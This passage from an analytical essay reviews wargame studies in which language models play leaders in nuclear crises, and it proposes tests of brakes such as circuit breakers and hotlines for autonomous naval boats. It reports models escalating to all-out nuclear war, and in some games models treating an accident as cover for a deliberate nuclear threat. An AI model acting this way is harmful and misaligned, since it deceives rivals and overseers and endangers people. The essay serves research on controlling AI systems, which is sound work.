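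GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale that ends at 1,000 with all-out nuclear war, the highest step it reached was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. But the deadlines came with different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the stories may account for part of the difference.

Payne also built in accidents, which makes the study more relevant to autonomous weapons than most. Occasionally the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that model. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower nuclear step and ended up in all-out nuclear war because of an accident. In other games, models described an accident as an opportunity in their written reasoning, for example as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. This gives a rival one more reason to doubt a claim of an accident.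 Payne didn't run the same crises with and without a hotline or any other brake, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped.

#### Do the models or the games cause the escalation?

Other simulations found very little escalation. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), language models faced three geopolitical scenarios and could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated in only one of more than 700 decisions. In a championship scenario, they chose the same kind of gamble 85.6% of the time when the researchers framed it as a way to avoid a loss.

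League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, may have found part of the explanation. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. The analysts then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

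League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that their results are inconclusive. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Other analysts blame the models' training data, which contains far more writing about deterrence and nuclear strategy than about backing down.

I suspect that the set-up of the game matters at least as much as the model. Otherwise it is hard to explain why models use nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games under one set-up and escalate in only one of 700 decisions under another. A navy's instructions to an AI adviser may therefore matter as much as which adviser it buys. The same software could give very different advice if told to "hold the strait" than if told to "avoid a war over the strait".

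### Instructions to de-escalate

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) carried out the clearest trial of a brake on these systems. They rebuilt the 14-day game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, and a peaceful starting point. They then changed the instructions or lowered the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and ran each version ten times.

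| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Told to balance goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

A few dozen extra words therefore cut escalation by more than half. The drop from lowering the temperature suggests some of the original escalation came from unlikely choices the model made more or less at random. Across the ten runs, the countries took about six nuclear actions with the original settings and none with the instruction to think about de-escalation.

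The de-escalation instruction slowed escalation but did not stop it. By the last day, the escalation score had risen to 6.5 with the instruction and 11.1 without it. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would get an excellent score.

An instruction to avoid escalation can also have the opposite effect. Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulations with and without three priorities from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often. It may have given too much weight to the first two. Commanders therefore can't assume that adding "avoid escalation" to the end of an AI adviser's orders will make it more cautious.

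### An adviser and a targeting program are different systems

A language model that plays a president reads a description of a crisis and, in seconds or minutes, writes a recommendation that a person can reject. Its mistakes are errors of judgement about threats, reputation and what the other side will do. A patrol boat's targeting program labels objects in camera or radar data, for example as "warship", many times a second and without taking reputation into account.

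The high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore not evidence of whether armed boats would start a fight. To make a boat less likely to shoot, a navy would have to write a stricter firing rule or require the classifier to be more certain before the boat may fire. Instructing the classifier to consider de-escalation would not work.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes both the risk of a flash war and the risk that planners will rely on flawed recommendations they can't inspect. Engagement limits and circuit breakers don't address the second risk.

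The simulations are more relevant to minute 40 in the strait. If leaders or their staffs ask a language model what to do next, they will be under time pressure, with ships already lost, and may accept the answer too readily, as participants did in the drone-strike experiments. The same applies to an officer who asks a model whether it is safe to restart a halted force. The two kinds of system will also become harder to separate if armed forces let language models direct groups of drones.

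### How far to trust the results

A small number of runs leaves much uncertainty about how well a brake works. If ten simulations with a brake in place produce no nuclear attacks, the true rate could still be as high as one simulation in four. Running more simulations of the same model would narrow that range but, as League and Dawson point out, would not remove the model's biases.

War games are much easier to repeat with AI players than with people, and using people creates other problems. Their careers and countries do not depend on the result. League and Dawson also note that games push players to act, whereas real leaders can often do nothing for a while. Both effects could make a game more violent than a real crisis. On the other hand, experts playing a game are not exhausted, frightened or under pressure from a superior, which could make it less violent.

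Invented scenarios can also lead a model to repeat history. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a superpower might similarly follow Cold War writing about superpowers instead of responding to the crisis in the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English and examines whether using another language could make a model more restrained.

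The results also depend on how researchers score actions. Lamparth and colleagues count gathering foreign intelligence and using the armed forces to preserve the status quo as aggressive actions. They admit that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players. A study testing whether a brake prevents war would need a stricter definition of aggression.

### A better test

The strait would make a suitable scenario because it has few moving parts. Researchers could run it in five versions:

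1. Both navies' boats are under remote control, and a person approves each shot.
2. The boats are autonomous and have no brakes beyond the operators' halt command.
3. The autonomous boats may attack once before a person must authorise more.
4. The autonomous boats have a circuit breaker that makes them fall back to human approval.
5. The autonomous boats follow an agreed distance rule, and the two control rooms have a hotline.

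Comparing remote-controlled boats with autonomous boats that have no extra brakes would measure the effect of automation. Comparing autonomous boats with and without each brake would measure the effect of that brake. The organizers should randomly assign each pair of teams to a version of the game, so that cautious officers don't all end up with the circuit breaker.

Chance should also decide what goes wrong. In some games a boat swerves to avoid a fishing net, and in others it really is attacking. If every alarm were false, a brake that simply disarmed the boats would get a perfect score. Some games also include jamming that blocks the halt command, decoys that trip the breaker or a forged loss-of-control signal. The players must not know in advance what will happen.

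The teams must also be free to break the rules, or the game can't test whether they would abandon them in a serious crisis. The researchers should record when each team switches off its breaker or ignores the hotline, and what the team knew at the time.

They should publish their measures before the first game, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards:

| Outcome | Possible definition | Best way to measure it |
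|---|---|---|
| Attacks before the halt | Missiles fired between the first mistaken shot and the last boat's halt | Trials of real boats with simulated missiles, plus computer simulations |
| Losses while halted | People and craft lost to attacks between the halt and the restart | Computer simulations that include real attacks |
| Crises that become wars | A leader orders an attack outside the strait within two days of game time | Games with human players |

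Attacks before the halt are the easiest to measure. A navy could put 12 unarmed boats on a test range, feed them a false target, jam some of the radios and count the simulated shots. Nobody would have to play the role of a president. If a second team's boats could return simulated fire, the test logs would also give a first estimate of the reply ratio.

A brake's effect on how often crises become wars is much harder to detect. Suppose 30% of crises become wars without a brake and 15% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 120 crises with the brake and 120 without. With two teams in each crisis, that would take 480 teams, ten times as many as in the Stanford game. With only 48 teams, they could run 12 crises with the brake and 12 without, and would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 70% to 20%. Teams could play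 several crises each, but what they learned in one would affect how they played the next.

AI players could fill part of the gap. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying only the players' goals and how they choose moves. Adding a brake as a third factor would be a modest extension. The results would describe that model, so researchers would have to compare them with a smaller set of human games before drawing conclusions about people.

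The three outcomes should stay separate, because how to weigh them depends on where the boats are, and a single combined score would hide that. In the earlier examples, a breaker reduced the wrong attacks from 80 to 8 when the drones shared a fault, but let about 30 more explosive boats through when the attack was real. If a commander considers each boat that gets through as bad as ten wrong attacks, the breaker is worth having only where shared faults are more than about four times as common as mass attacks. Such a ratio is plausible on a peacetime patrol but much less so in a war.

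No test can include the rival's real software, so the researchers would have to guess B's firing rules. They should try many versions, from boats that fire only when hit to boats that fire at anything approaching fast. A brake that works against nearly all of them is a much safer choice than one that works only if B's boats behave like A's.
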